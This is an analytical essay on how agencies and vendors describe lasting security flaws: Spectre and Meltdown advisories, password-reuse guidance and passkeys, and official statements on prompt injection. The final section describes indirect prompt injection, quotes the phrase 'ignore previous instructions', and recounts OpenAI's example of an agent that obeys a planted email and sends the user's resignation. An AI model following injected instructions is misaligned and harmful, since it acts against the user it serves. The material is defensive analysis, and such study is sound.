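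CERT/CC had written "Replace CPU hardware" under "Solution". VentureBeat reported that CERT/CC also advised installing patches but warned that these would only "mitigate the underlying hardware vulnerability". The blog post *Tracking changes in CERT bulletins and Nessus plugins using Vulners Time Machine* (2018) preserves three versions of the passage, which the search engine Vulners captured on 4 January.

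| Time of capture | Advice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | Replace CPU hardware | "CPU architecture design choices" are the main cause, and only replacement removes the vulnerability fully |
| 17:11 | Replace CPU hardware | "CPU implementation optimization choices" are the main cause, and only replacement removes the vulnerability fully |
| 18:54 | Apply updates | Operating system updates and some application updates "mitigate these attacks" |

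The post does not give a time zone, but an email helps to establish one. At 16:30 UTC, Hanyecz (2018) quoted the advice to replace hardware, including the wording about "implementation optimization choices", to a mailing list of network operators and asked whether everyone was "frantically ripping CPUs out of servers" (*Security Kernel-memory-leaking Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign*). The email's timing fits if the capture times are also in UTC and Vulners lagged slightly behind the page. CERT/CC would then have withdrawn the advice between 11:30 am and 1:54 pm Eastern on 4 January, about 13 to 16 hours after US-CERT sent readers to the note.

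The change from "architecture" to "implementation" looks like a technical correction. It made the wording more accurate, since caches and predictions are not part of the architecture. The advice stayed the same at first.

CERT/CC continued to edit the note, which reached revision 231 in January 2022. The section headed "Consider CPU Options" contains CERT/CC's remarks on how impractical replacement is and how long the flaw will last in new hardware. The passage is undated, but CERT/CC probably wrote it some time after the reversal, since it mentions early reports of patched machines running slowly.

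On 4 January, CERT/CC withdrew a piece of advice and deleted a statement of fact, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware". It could have kept that statement while telling people to install updates. It also replaced "the underlying hardware vulnerability" with "these attacks". After these changes, the only hint in the advice that anything would remain after patching was the word "mitigate".

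### Why CERT/CC changed the note

CERT/CC told VentureBeat soon afterwards that it was "not currently recommending hardware replacement" because the problem arose from a complex interaction between processors and operating systems. It said it wanted to give "accurate, actionable" advice and was still learning about the problem through its own tests and from vendors and researchers.

Critics had also objected that replacement was impractical, according to FCW's *Feds face limited options for Meltdown, Spectre bugs* (2018). Curtis Dukes of the non-profit Center for Internet Security told FCW that the cost made it a "non-starter" for most organisations. There were also almost no unaffected machines to buy. Business Insider's *The US Government brutally laid out the magnitude* pointed out that few powerful modern processors worked without speculative execution. CERT/CC's surviving list of 46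 vendors marks 36 as affected and seven as unknown. The three unaffected vendors include Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, but none of the three makes mainstream PCs or servers. Schneier, in *The Security of Pretty Much Every Computer on the Planet*, called "Throw it away and buy a new one" terrible security advice, but expected to hear it more often as flaws were found in devices that nobody could patch.

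Intel's part in the reversal is less clear. VentureBeat learned of the new wording from an Intel spokeswoman, Agnes Kwan, who wrote that CERT/CC had corrected "some inaccuracies". She added that Intel was working with CERT/CC to change the phrase "some application updates" as well. So Intel was in contact with CERT/CC about the text, and it had a great deal to lose if customers or courts concluded that it owed people new processors. No public document shows that Intel asked for the advice on replacement to go. The later history of the note suggests that CERT/CC did not simply take dictation, because the phrase Kwan objected to is still there, with "CPU microcode updates" added beside it. (Microcode is the layer of instructions inside a processor that its maker can update.)

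Replacing the processors was impractical, which is enough to explain the new advice but not why CERT/CC deleted the factual sentence. Manion still believed that sentence six months later, when he told the senators that most of the vulnerabilities could be fully resolved only with newly designed processors, and cited Intel's written reply to a House committee. CERT/CC may have thought the fact would distract people from installing updates, or it may have deleted the whole paragraph in a hurry.

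By July, Manion also expressed more doubt about the updates than was in the note. Some had made machines crash or fail to start, and an early Meltdown patch for Windows 7 accidentally let any user read the operating system's memory. He advised people to consider carefully whether they needed the updates. Cloud providers had the most to gain because their customers run their own code on shared machines, while individual users might gain little. He advised operators of industrial control systems to test thoroughly before changing anything.

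### What other agencies told people to do

US-CERT, a government team that later became part of CISA, issued its own alert at 1:47 pm on 4 January. It warned that, because the weakness lay in the processor's architecture, patching "may not fully address these vulnerabilities in all cases". If the Vulners times are in UTC, Intel declared its systems immune, US-CERT issued this warning, and Vulners recorded CERT/CC's new advice to apply updates, all within 50 minutes.

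US-CERT later softened the alert. In the archived version, CISA describes Spectre as "not easily patched" but harder to exploit, and no longer warns that patches could slow machines by up to 30%. US-CERT probably made the change in January, when the revision log shows edits to the relevant sections on the 9th, 18th and 31st. In the same version, CISA calls Meltdown "a bug" and Spectre "a flaw", the two words Intel had rejected.

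In *Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors*, issued on 4 January 2018, the NSA wrote that there were "no fundamental hardware mitigations available" and that operators therefore had to install software patches. This wording leaves open whether a hardware fix would ever exist. The NSA dropped the statement from its *Updated Guidance for Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors*, issued in January 2019, which listed firmware, microcode and software updates and directed readers to a web page that could keep up with the "continued pace of discovery". The NSA did not explain the omission, which may have reflected the new chips that Intel had promised.

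Canada's response centre, CCIRC (2018), recommended updates but said organisations "may consider a replacement of CPU hardware" if mitigation was unsuccessful. It did not explain how an organisation would recognise failure, and it warned in the same alert that attacks leave no traces. The idea of replacement probably came from CERT/CC's note, which the alert lists as a reference. Tanzania's national team, TZ-CERT (2018), repeated US-CERT's sentence about patching almost word for word and added that replacement might be necessary in the worst case. CERT/CC had corrected its page, but weaker versions of the withdrawn advice remained in other countries' guidance.

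The British guidance, NCSC's *'Meltdown' and 'Spectre' guidance*, is dated 13 February 2018, but the text is older. A copy on a trade association's website, IABM's *'Meltdown' and 'Spectre' guidance* (2018), is marked as created on 4 January. The NCSC told administrators to patch and to check that they were not using unsupported devices, "as these will not be fixed". It did not say that supported devices would also keep the weakness, so a reader could easily conclude that patching removed it. It was more explicit than most about Spectre's effect on applications, explaining that software makers had to update their compilers, which turn source code into programs, and then rebuild the programs.

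| Statement | Cause named | Permanence stated | Action asked | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 3 January | Misuse of devices "operating as designed" | None | Install updates | Computer owners |
| CERT/CC, 3 January | Choices in processor design | Only replacing the hardware removes it fully | Replace the processor; install patches | Owners of affected machines |
| CERT/CC, surviving note | Processor hardware | It will persist in hardware on sale, for an unstated time | Install updates; compare processors before buying | Owners and buyers |
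| CISA (as US-CERT), 4 January | Processor architecture | Patches may not fully address it | Consult vendors, patch, watch performance | Users and administrators |
| NSA, 4 January | Processor architecture | No hardware mitigation "available" | Install patches (mandatory) | Operators of US national security systems |
| CCIRC, 4 January | Processor hardware | None, but mitigation may fail | Install updates; if they fail, consider replacement | Organisations |
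| NCSC, 4 January or earlier | Techniques that speed up processors | Only for unsupported devices | Patch; stop using unsupported devices; rebuild software | Business administrators |

Only CERT/CC, in the first version of its note, stated plainly that the flaw would remain after every patch, but it also gave an instruction that almost nobody could follow. The other bodies recommended feasible steps but were vaguer about what would remain afterwards. An agency could have been both clear and practical by writing that updates would make attacks harder, that the weakness would remain until the machine was retired, and that strangers' code should therefore not run on machines holding valuable secrets. CERT/CC's surviving note contains most of this, including that shared machines and cloud systems are the most exposed, but the points are scattered through a long document.

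The press often mistook CERT/CC's statements for the government's. Business Insider's headline attributed the note to the US government, and Softpedia's *Security org provides awkward advice in CPU bug saga* (2018) attributed it to US-CERT. The attention may have made it harder for CERT/CC to keep a bleak sentence in the note while it worked out the details.

### A score of 4.4 out of 10

CERT/CC gave the flaws a base score of 4.4 under CVSS version 2, near the bottom of the medium range. It based the score on a moderately difficult attack by someone who already has an account on the machine and can run code there. Such an attack would expose all the machine's data without changing or destroying any.

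CVSS then adjusts the base score for current circumstances. CERT/CC recorded that only demonstration attacks existed, which multiplies the score by 0.90, and that an official fix was available, which multiplies it by 0.87:

4.4 × 0.90 × 0.87 ≈ 3.4

If CERT/CC had recorded the remedy as "unavailable", the last factor would have been 1 and the result about 4.0. So even in a scoring system with an entry for remedies, a flaw with no fix scored only about half a point higher than one with a complete fix. A further adjustment for organisations that place great importance on secrecy brought the score to 5.1.

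A modest score was defensible for a single machine in January 2018. CCIRC knew of no confirmed attacks, and Manion later thought the publicity had arguably exceeded the actual risk. But the base score does not reflect how many computers a flaw affects, how long it lasts, how much mitigations slow computers down, what variants researchers have yet to find, or what a thief might do with a stolen password. An administrator who handles the highest scores first would put Spectre far down the list. That ranking is reasonable for scheduling this month's patches, but it is a poor guide to which computers to buy.

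### How AMD announces new variants

Researchers had published three more variants by the time Manion testified, and others have followed since. In 2024, six years after the first disclosure, CERT/CC published *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to speculative race conditions*, a note on an attack called GhostRace. It used the earlier flaw to identify the processors at risk, writing that those vulnerable to Spectre variant 1 were "likely affected".

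AMD still announces some discoveries as new vulnerabilities, but it has decided that others involve nothing new to announce. In July 2025, The Hacker News' *AMD Warns of New Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) reported that AMD had announced a new set of vulnerabilities across a broad range of its chips, in which the timing of instructions could reveal information.

In April 2026, AMD published a statement concerning every processor in its Zen family, which it has sold since 2017. Two researchers in South Korea had reported a way to leak data by exploiting competition for a chip's internal resources. AMD (2026) concluded that they had found a "disclosure gadget", meaning a piece of code that could form part of a Spectre attack, and that its existing guidance "remains effective and applicable". It referred readers to a white paper for programmers.

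A second case that month concerned how broadly AMD had described an older flaw. In 2021 it had assigned a CVE to floating-point value injection, in which a processor briefly works with a wrong number. Six researchers reported a version that did not need "denormal" inputs (numbers extremely close to zero) and considered it a new issue. AMD (2026) replied that it had never described the 2021 flaw as specifically requiring such inputs, so the old CVE covered the new attack and the old advice "remains valid".

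In one undated advisory, AMD described a timing leak in instructions that repeat an operation on a string of data as a variant of known techniques "rather than a new vulnerability". In another, *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution*, it used similar words about a method of chaining together fragments of a program's own code while the processor is following a wrong guess. The researchers had also built a tool that finds usable fragments more easily, which could reduce the effort an attack takes even if the underlying weakness was old.

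AMD has a reasonable case for not assigning a separate CVE when the same protective coding stops both the old attack and the new one, because a new CVE would send administrators looking for a patch that does not exist. The CVE rules on shared numbers also support this practice. But the vendor makes the first judgement about its own product, and anyone who counts CVEs will underestimate how much research on Spectre continues. Advice that "remains effective" also protects only software whose developers have followed it.

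The intended audience has also changed. In January 2018 the agencies mostly told people who run computers to install updates, while AMD's notices on these techniques are for people who write software. A company that only uses the chips has nothing to install, and it cannot easily check whether its suppliers have read the white paper. Intel gave similar advice about PortSmash, a timing attack that does not depend on speculation, saying in a statement to SecurityWeek that software could be protected through "side channel safe development practices".

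AMD sometimes declines to fix a flaw. In a February 2026 list of vulnerabilities in its Athlon and Ryzen chips, most entries shown for the Ryzen 3000 desktop series give a firmware version and a release date. For CVE-2024-21961, AMD (2026) wrote "No fix planned" and referred readers to three published errata. The list does not identify this as a Spectre-class flaw, but the phrase is plainer than anything in the notices about Spectre. It also presents the lack of a fix as AMD's decision rather than a fact about the chip.

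A vendor can also declare an attack "outside the threat model", meaning that the product is not meant to withstand it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* applies the phrase to an attack on a feature that protects cloud customers' data, because the attacker needs physical access to the machine. AMD still released mitigations in December 2025 and called them "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra layer of protection.

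Individual variants can still receive their own entries, usually as minor flaws. vuln.today's *Exposure of Sensitive Information during Transient Execution (CWE-1420)* (2026) lists an AMD flaw from April 2026 that could leak data through the part of the chip that divides fractional numbers. The flaw's severity score is 2.0 out of 10.

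## Public statements about password reuse

Password reuse has no disclosure date, so agencies address it in guidance that they revise every few years. Their usual advice was once simply not to reuse passwords. In 2015 British officials accepted that people would reuse them anyway, and in 2026 they told the public to stop using passwords wherever a passkey is available.

### Britain accepts some reuse

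British advice changed in 2015, when CESG published *Password Guidance* for the people who set password policy in organisations. CESG was the part of GCHQ that advised on information security until the NCSC took over its work the following year. Users were usually told to remember every password and never to share, reuse or write one down, but the typical user had dozens. CESG called these rules "impossible" and admitted that its own earlier guidance had encouraged complex passwords.

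CESG cited a survey in which people in the UK had an average of 22 online passwords each, and a study at a Scottish NHS trust, *Blaming Noncompliance Is Too Convenient*, in which 63% of users admitted reusing theirs. CESG took much the same view as the one expressed in the study's title, writing that "given the infeasibility of memorising multiple passwords, many are likely to be re-used".

It then set limits on reuse instead of forbidding it. It said people should reuse a password only if a thief who learned it could not reach more valuable data on another system. They should never use the same password at home and at work, and administrators needed a separate one for their privileged accounts. Florencio and colleagues had derived a similar strategy from the limits of memory a year earlier. The advice is hard to follow because people have to know which of their accounts give access to others.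 For example, an email account that holds nothing valuable may still receive the password reset links for a bank.

CESG therefore blamed organisations that asked too much of their users. It also concluded that even services that hold nothing of value should never store passwords as plain text, because a thief could try those passwords on more important accounts.

*Helping end users to manage their passwords* (Teitler, 2016) reprinted guidance in which the NCSC argued that people with "a much smaller set of things to do" were more likely to do them. A later revision of the guidance advocated "a greater reliance on technical defenses and organizational processes", according to TechRadar's *Passwords are still a problem for UK businesses*. Keeper Security's chief executive, who wrote the TechRadar article, blamed organisations' management of passwords rather than a lack of education. Keeper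 sells a password manager, so it benefits if companies accept this explanation.

### NIST gives the work to the service

NIST's login guidelines apply to US federal agencies. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so changing the verb can change what agencies must do.

In the 2017 edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, NIST attributed weak passwords to people's "limited ability to memorize complex, arbitrary secrets". NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* states that the agency's approach "puts the burden on the verifier, rather than the subscriber", where the verifier is the service that checks the login. But NIST was mainly concerned with guessing attacks, and its 2017 rules on choosing and checking passwords contain no instruction against reusing a password elsewhere.

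NIST withdrew security questions, such as the name of a first pet, as a way of logging in. One reason was that they encourage people to give the same answers on several sites, "which is a problem if any of them is compromised". The same objection applies to passwords, but NIST kept those. They were by far the most common way to log in, and NIST may have seen no practical replacement.

In Revision 4 of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) write that distinct passwords are important for avoiding "password stuffing", their term for credential stuffing. This statement is in a usability section that NIST labels "informative", so it is not binding. In the same passage, they observe that people recall passwords more easily when they have fewer of them. Their table of sixteen threats to login credentials does not include a password leaked from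 another site.

The binding rules changed as follows.

| Subject | 2017 edition | Revision 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular forced changes | Services should not require them | Services shall not require them |
| Rules such as "include a digit and a symbol" | Services should not impose them | Services shall not impose them |
| Password managers | Services should let users paste passwords, which helps managers work | Services shall allow managers and automatic filling |
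| Common or compromised passwords | Services shall refuse them | Services shall refuse them |
| Minimum length | 8 characters | 15 characters, or 8 with a second factor |
| Logins that a fake site cannot capture, at the middle of three assurance levels | Not required | Services must offer one |

TechSpot reported that an earlier draft of revision 4 required at least eight characters and only recommended 15. The longer minimum makes passwords harder to guess, but it could lead people who rely on memory to reuse them more.

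Both editions treat human memory as a limit that services have to design around. Temoshok and colleagues also hold users responsible for protecting their passwords and not disclosing them, but do not extend that responsibility to reuse.

CISA asks consumers to change their habits and organisations to change their technology. Through its Secure Our World campaign, it asks the public to use a long, random and unique password for every account, use a password manager and turn on a second factor. Since 2022, it has told organisations that phishing-resistant login methods, including the technology behind passkeys, are the "gold standard".

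### Measures that work when users change nothing

If people are going to keep reusing passwords, a service needs measures that protect those who ignore its advice. Most recommended measures protect them only partly.

| Measure | What it does about a reused password | If users change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Screening new passwords against a list | Refuses it if it is on the list when the user chooses it | Covers new passwords only |
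| Dropping forced expiry | Nothing directly, but users have fewer passwords to learn | Takes effect, but stops no attack |
| Supporting password managers | Makes it easy to replace with a unique one | No effect |
| Optional second factor | Makes it insufficient for those who turn the factor on | No effect |
| Compulsory second factor | Makes it insufficient for everyone | Works, at the cost of an extra step |
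| Offering passkeys | Makes it useless once the account stops accepting passwords | No effect unless the service makes the switch |
| Watching for unusual logins | May reveal a thief who has used it | Works in part |

Screening new passwords against a list of common or leaked ones is of limited use against reuse. If a customer uses maple-otter-kettle-91 at both a shop and a bank, and the shop's database leaks, the bank's list may not include that password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* argues that very large lists add little security, because the list is meant to stop guessing and services already limit failed guesses. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* adds that a huge list would frustrate people trying to choose a memorable password.

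That argument holds for guessing but not for credential stuffing. The customer's password is long and unusual, so a short list of common passwords will not include it. The thief needs only one attempt, so the limit on failed guesses never applies. A list of every leaked password would catch it, but only if the customer chose it for the bank after the leak, because NIST requires the check only when somebody sets or changes a password. For existing customers, the bank must force a change if it has evidence that the password is compromised, but the rule does not require it to look for that evidence.

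The case for dropping forced expiry is also slightly weaker for reused passwords. CESG wrote that regular changes do more harm than good, because users choose minor variations of the old password and thieves usually exploit a stolen one immediately. NIST added that attackers can apply the same variations. But a list of passwords stolen from a shop may circulate for years before anyone tries it at a particular bank. Changing the bank password in the meantime could shut the thief out, unless the thief guesses the variation. Dropping expiry is still probably right, because constant changes make it harder for people to remember separate passwords.

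Requiring a second factor is the strongest of these measures for a service that still uses passwords. It protects even careless customers, because a leaked password alone no longer opens the account. Many services have left the second factor optional, which became an issue for regulators after the breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe.

### The NCSC changes its mind about passkeys

In January 2025 the NCSC said that it was not yet "ready to recommend" passkeys "for mass adoption", and that it still had to recommend options combining a password with something extra. Its doubts included the confusing variety of names for passkeys and a lack of consensus about when to use them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Backs Passkeys, Hailing a New Era of Sign-in*.

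On 23 April 2026 the NCSC reversed that position. In *Leave passwords in the past*, it announced that it would no longer recommend passwords to individuals where passkeys were available, and described passwords as "no longer resilient enough for the contemporary world". This description places the fault in the technology. The NCSC said it had changed its advice because the industry had made enough progress with passkeys, and did not argue that people had become worse at managing passwords in those fifteen months.

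A technical paper published with the announcement concluded that passkeys were at least as secure as the strongest password with two-step verification, and generally more secure. The NCSC explained in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* that the paper considers logins from an individual user's perspective. The agency advised businesses to offer customers passkeys by default, but the existing advice for their own logins was to use single sign-on, in which one login opens many services. CESG had already recommended single sign-on in 2015 to reduce the burden on staff.

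Password reuse played only a small part in the public case for the change. The announcement mentions that nobody can reuse a passkey, but it emphasises phishing, speed and convenience more. The paper's evidence points more towards passwords that attackers guess or already have. Bhadauriya (2026), in *The UK's NCSC made the strongest official case for passkeys*, reports that the paper draws on Microsoft figures in which guessing and credential stuffing make up 97% of attacks on credentials. Phishing that relays a victim's login to the real site makes up under 1%. These shares measure how common each attack is, so they don't show how many accounts thieves opened by each method. Most credential stuffing attempts fail, and a phishing attack on one person may be far more likely to succeed. The 97% also includes guessing, which doesn't depend on reuse as credential stuffing does.

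### How Microsoft, Google and Apple describe the end of passwords

Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software stores most people's passkeys, announced the end of the password well before the NCSC did. Apple introduced passkeys in 2022 as credentials "designed to replace passwords". Google announced support for them in May 2023 under the headline "The beginning of the end of the password". Microsoft wrote in December 2024 that "the password era is ending", and since May 2025 it has set up new accounts without a password by default. None of the three gave a date for the end of passwords. All three have a commercial interest in the change, because customers have a reason to stay with the company that stores their passkeys.

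Biometric Update's *UK NCSC formally recommends switch to passkeys, reversing decades of guidance* notes that the NCSC's slogan echoed the language of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops passkey standards. The NCSC had consulted the group before making its decision. But it was probably not just repeating the industry's message, since it had held back from recommending passkeys in January 2025.

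The most prominent adoption figure also comes from a vendor. Google told the NCSC that just over 50% of active users of its services in the UK had registered a passkey, which Computer Weekly reported as the highest uptake anywhere. Google counted registrations rather than logins, and someone can register a passkey and still type a password. Google has also created some passkeys automatically on Android phones. This helps reach people who would never have set one up, but it also means the 50% includes people who made no decision to change.

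The figure also covers only Google accounts. The same people may have dozens of others, many on small sites that have never offered a passkey. The share of all accounts that no longer accept a password would be a better measure of the effect on credential stuffing, but neither Google nor the NCSC gave it.

Services also have a financial reason to switch to passkeys. The NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations that passkeys would save them "significant costs" on text messages, as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says it's time to switch to passkeys*. The UK government expects to save several million pounds a year by offering passkeys on its own digital services. Such savings might persuade a company that would not spend money to protect careless customers.

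### Recovery and leftover passwords

The main objection to passkeys is that they often add a secure way into an account without removing the insecure ones. Microsoft acknowledged this in December 2024, when it wrote that an account with both a passkey and a password was still at risk of phishing, and that its eventual goal was to remove passwords completely. Such an account is also still at risk of credential stuffing if its password has been reused.

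Services that remove passwords still need a way to restore access for people who lose their phones. Temoshok and colleagues call the replacement of lost credentials "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms". Call centres are expensive, so companies tend to choose cheaper methods, which are often less secure. An attacker may also talk a human agent into granting access. If the company sends a reset link by email, the account is only as safe as the customer's mailbox, which may have a reused password.

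Copying passkeys between devices through a cloud service makes losing a phone less serious, but it concentrates the risk in the cloud account. Temoshok and colleagues list among their threats a cloud service that stores login keys and requires only a single factor for access. If that factor is a reused password, one leak elsewhere could expose every passkey stored there. Their remedy is to require two factors.

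Supporters of passkeys can reply that this is still a large improvement, because credential stuffing is automated, while persuading a call centre to reset an account takes effort for each victim. Services can also strengthen recovery. Temoshok and colleagues say that nobody should be able to use one factor to obtain a different one, so a password alone must not be enough to get new backup codes. They also require services to notify users when somebody recovers their account.

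The argument that passkeys fix password reuse is convincing where a service has removed the password and account recovery does not depend on a weakly protected mailbox. In other cases, passkeys only reduce the risk. People will still need their passwords for some time, and the British government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign warns them not to "simply forget all their passwords".

### Has any agency called password reuse unfixable?

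None of the agencies discussed here has plainly said that password reuse is permanently unfixable. CESG came closest when it called reuse likely and wrote that users would "inevitably" find ways to cope with too many passwords, listing reuse as one of them. But it was describing how people respond to having too many passwords, and most of its advice was about reducing that burden.

The idea that agencies regard password reuse as permanent is an inference from their advice, and some of that advice is weak evidence for it. Second factors and passkeys also protect against other attacks, so an agency would have reason to recommend them even if it expected everyone to choose unique passwords. CESG's rule about when reuse is acceptable is better evidence, because an agency that expected reuse to stop would not need such a rule.

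Agencies also have a practical reason not to say that people will always reuse passwords, because some readers who still need passwords might take it as permission. Many sites do not offer passkeys, and the advice there is still to use a different password for each account. *Passkeys*, published by Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre, passes on the NCSC's recommendation, asks for "strong, unique passwords" wherever passkeys are unavailable, and describes reuse as one of the behaviours that leave accounts "highly vulnerable".

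## Public statements about prompt injection

Several bodies have come close to calling prompt injection a permanent problem, but the frankest of them have not given the strictest advice. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it, yet it still encourages people to use its browser agent. Six cyber agencies from five countries told organisations in joint guidance to keep AI agents away from anything sensitive, though they did not call the problem permanent.

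### Germany's warning in 2023

The earliest of these statements, BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections*, came out in German on 18 July 2023 and in English a few days later. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, instead of typing them to the model. Researchers at CISPA, a German information security research centre, had described such attacks that February. According to CISPA, they told OpenAI, Microsoft and other vendors, but the flaws were too complex to fix fully "yet".

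The BSI reproduced some of the attacks itself. It explained that people use text both to convey information and to give commands, and that language models bring this ambiguity into computing. It called the result "an intrinsic weakness of the current technology" and said such attacks were "fundamentally difficult to prevent". It knew of no reliable and lasting mitigation that did not also "significantly limit functionality".

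That last statement is more useful than a bare "never", because readers can learn from it what they could give up in return for safety. According to the BSI, a company could keep untrusted sources away from the model, require a person to approve critical actions, allow only actions that someone can undo, or run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment). In every case, the company should give the model only the tools it needs. The word "current" also left open the possibility that a different kind of model would not have the weakness.

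The BSI acknowledged that filters can block known attacks but work less well against variations, and that human approval can fail because a manipulated chatbot may persuade the user to authorise a malicious action. It still recommended human approval as one way to reduce the risk.

When the BSI published a longer guide to countermeasures, it still thought even the top AI providers were struggling to defend their models, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. CERT.at, Austria's national response team, took a similar view in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), which describes prompt injection as the latest case in a "never-ending story" of computers mistaking data for code.

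### How firmly the NCSC put it

The NCSC post of 8 December 2025 is the best-known official statement that prompt injection may be permanent. Its wording varies from one paragraph to the next. David C makes four separate statements about how long the problem will last:

- It is "very possible" that the attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.
- Language models are "inherently confusable", because the risk "can't be mitigated". He introduces this with "I'd argue".
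- Some risk will be left over, because prompt injection "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance".
- There is "a good chance" that it "will never be properly mitigated in the same way" as SQL injection.

The third statement is advice to potential buyers of security products, though it sounds the most final. Shortening it to "cannot be fully mitigated" turns it into a claim about all future research. David C states the second without hedging, but he presents it as his own argument. The other two are hedged predictions, and he is writing about current models. Together, the statements mean that he knows of no fix and thinks one is unlikely.

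David C's use of the word "mitigated" in his post causes some confusion. He writes that parameterised queries "properly" mitigate SQL injection, although they actually fix it. He also writes that the risk of prompt injection can't be mitigated, but then recommends several mitigations. A hurried reader could conclude that nothing helps, even though much of the post describes measures that do.

His most important advice is that a system "may not be a good use case for LLMs" if it is too sensitive for the remaining risk to be acceptable. To judge this, he suggests that the designer assume an injection will succeed and ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For an email agent, the question is whether its owner would let a stranger search the inbox and send messages, which a manager can answer without knowing how language models work.

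CERT/CC also advised people to stop using an affected product when it recommended replacing processors, but it withdrew the advice within a day. David C's advice is easier to follow because many of the systems he is worried about do not exist yet. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. That history is a good reason to warn people early, although prompt injection could turn out worse, because SQL injection had a real fix that developers could choose to use.

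The rest of the advice is about making attacks harder and detecting them. Microsoft researchers found that marking untrusted text as data makes injections less likely to work. Attackers will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so an agent's failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. David C has little faith in blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly. He also tells readers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

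### OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Its agent can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers soon showed how a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate it. On 22 December, two weeks after the NCSC post, the company published OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Near the end is the sentence that made the news: prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". (Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access.)

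Most of the post is about a system for finding attacks before criminals do. OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker, rewarding it when an attack worked.

1. The attacker model writes an injection.
2. A simulator shows it how the Atlas agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning.
3. The attacker model revises the injection and tries again, several times over.
4. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed, and adjusts the safeguards around it.

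OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers because they cannot see the agent's reasoning. In its demonstration, the attacker model plants an email containing malicious instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After OpenAI updated the agent, it noticed the injection and asked the user what to do.

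This is a sensible way to reduce risk, and it found some attacks that were new to OpenAI's human testers. But OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the update, so readers could not tell how much safer the agent had become. OpenAI acknowledged that the nature of the problem made firm guarantees "challenging".

OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites when it doesn't need an account, check each confirmation request carefully, and give specific instructions rather than "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". It acknowledged that specific instructions do not eliminate the risk. The resignation example illustrates this, since the request for an out-of-office reply was already specific.

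OpenAI did not name any task as too risky for the agent, which is the largest practical difference from the NCSC post. OpenAI says it wants users to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", while David C asks designers to assume that the agent will be fooled. The positions are compatible if OpenAI is describing a distant goal, but a user deciding what to do today would get quite different impressions.

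### Does the comparison shift responsibility to users?

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, which people can learn to guard against, while prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the model, which OpenAI must find a technical way to fix. It said the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents can acceptably fall for scams because people do.

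The criticism is right that OpenAI can change the model. The company retrained its agent and sent the new version to every Atlas user, which nobody could do for the victims of telephone fraud, so the comparison makes OpenAI sound more helpless than it is. Users are also badly placed to take some of the precautions. The BSI pointed out in 2023 that people usually can't see the malicious instructions, because attackers can hide or encode them.

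Most of OpenAI's December post concerns the company's own work, so it is less fair to suggest that OpenAI left the problem to its users. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, develops the comparison and puts more of the burden on developers. It uses the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends that developers build the same controls for an agent that they would put on a human in its position.

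OpenAI describes one such control in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, which looks for cases where the agent is about to send a third party information it learned during the conversation. ChatGPT then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The user still sometimes makes the final decision, but a specific piece of data is easier to judge than a general request for permission.

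In the March post, OpenAI also says it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but warns that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. This is consistent with the December post, because an agent could be harder to fool than any human and still be fooled occasionally.

OpenAI's general explainer, *Understanding prompt injections*, repeats the comparison with phishing and scams, and goes further by defining prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". Readers will learn from this definition that AIs can be tricked, as people can, but it obscures the cause, which is that the model has no reliable way to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's text.

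The industry assigns users a substantial share of the responsibility for managing agents safely. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, writes in an issue brief that the potential damage from an agent's failure "scales directly" with the trust and permissions a user has granted. It adds that users need the knowledge to manage agents safely and an easy way to revoke permissions. This is accurate, but vendors decide which permissions a product requests and how it behaves by default, and most users will probably accept the defaults.

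### "Only" low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the NCSC, CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies published it on 1 May 2026. In the introduction, they tell organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

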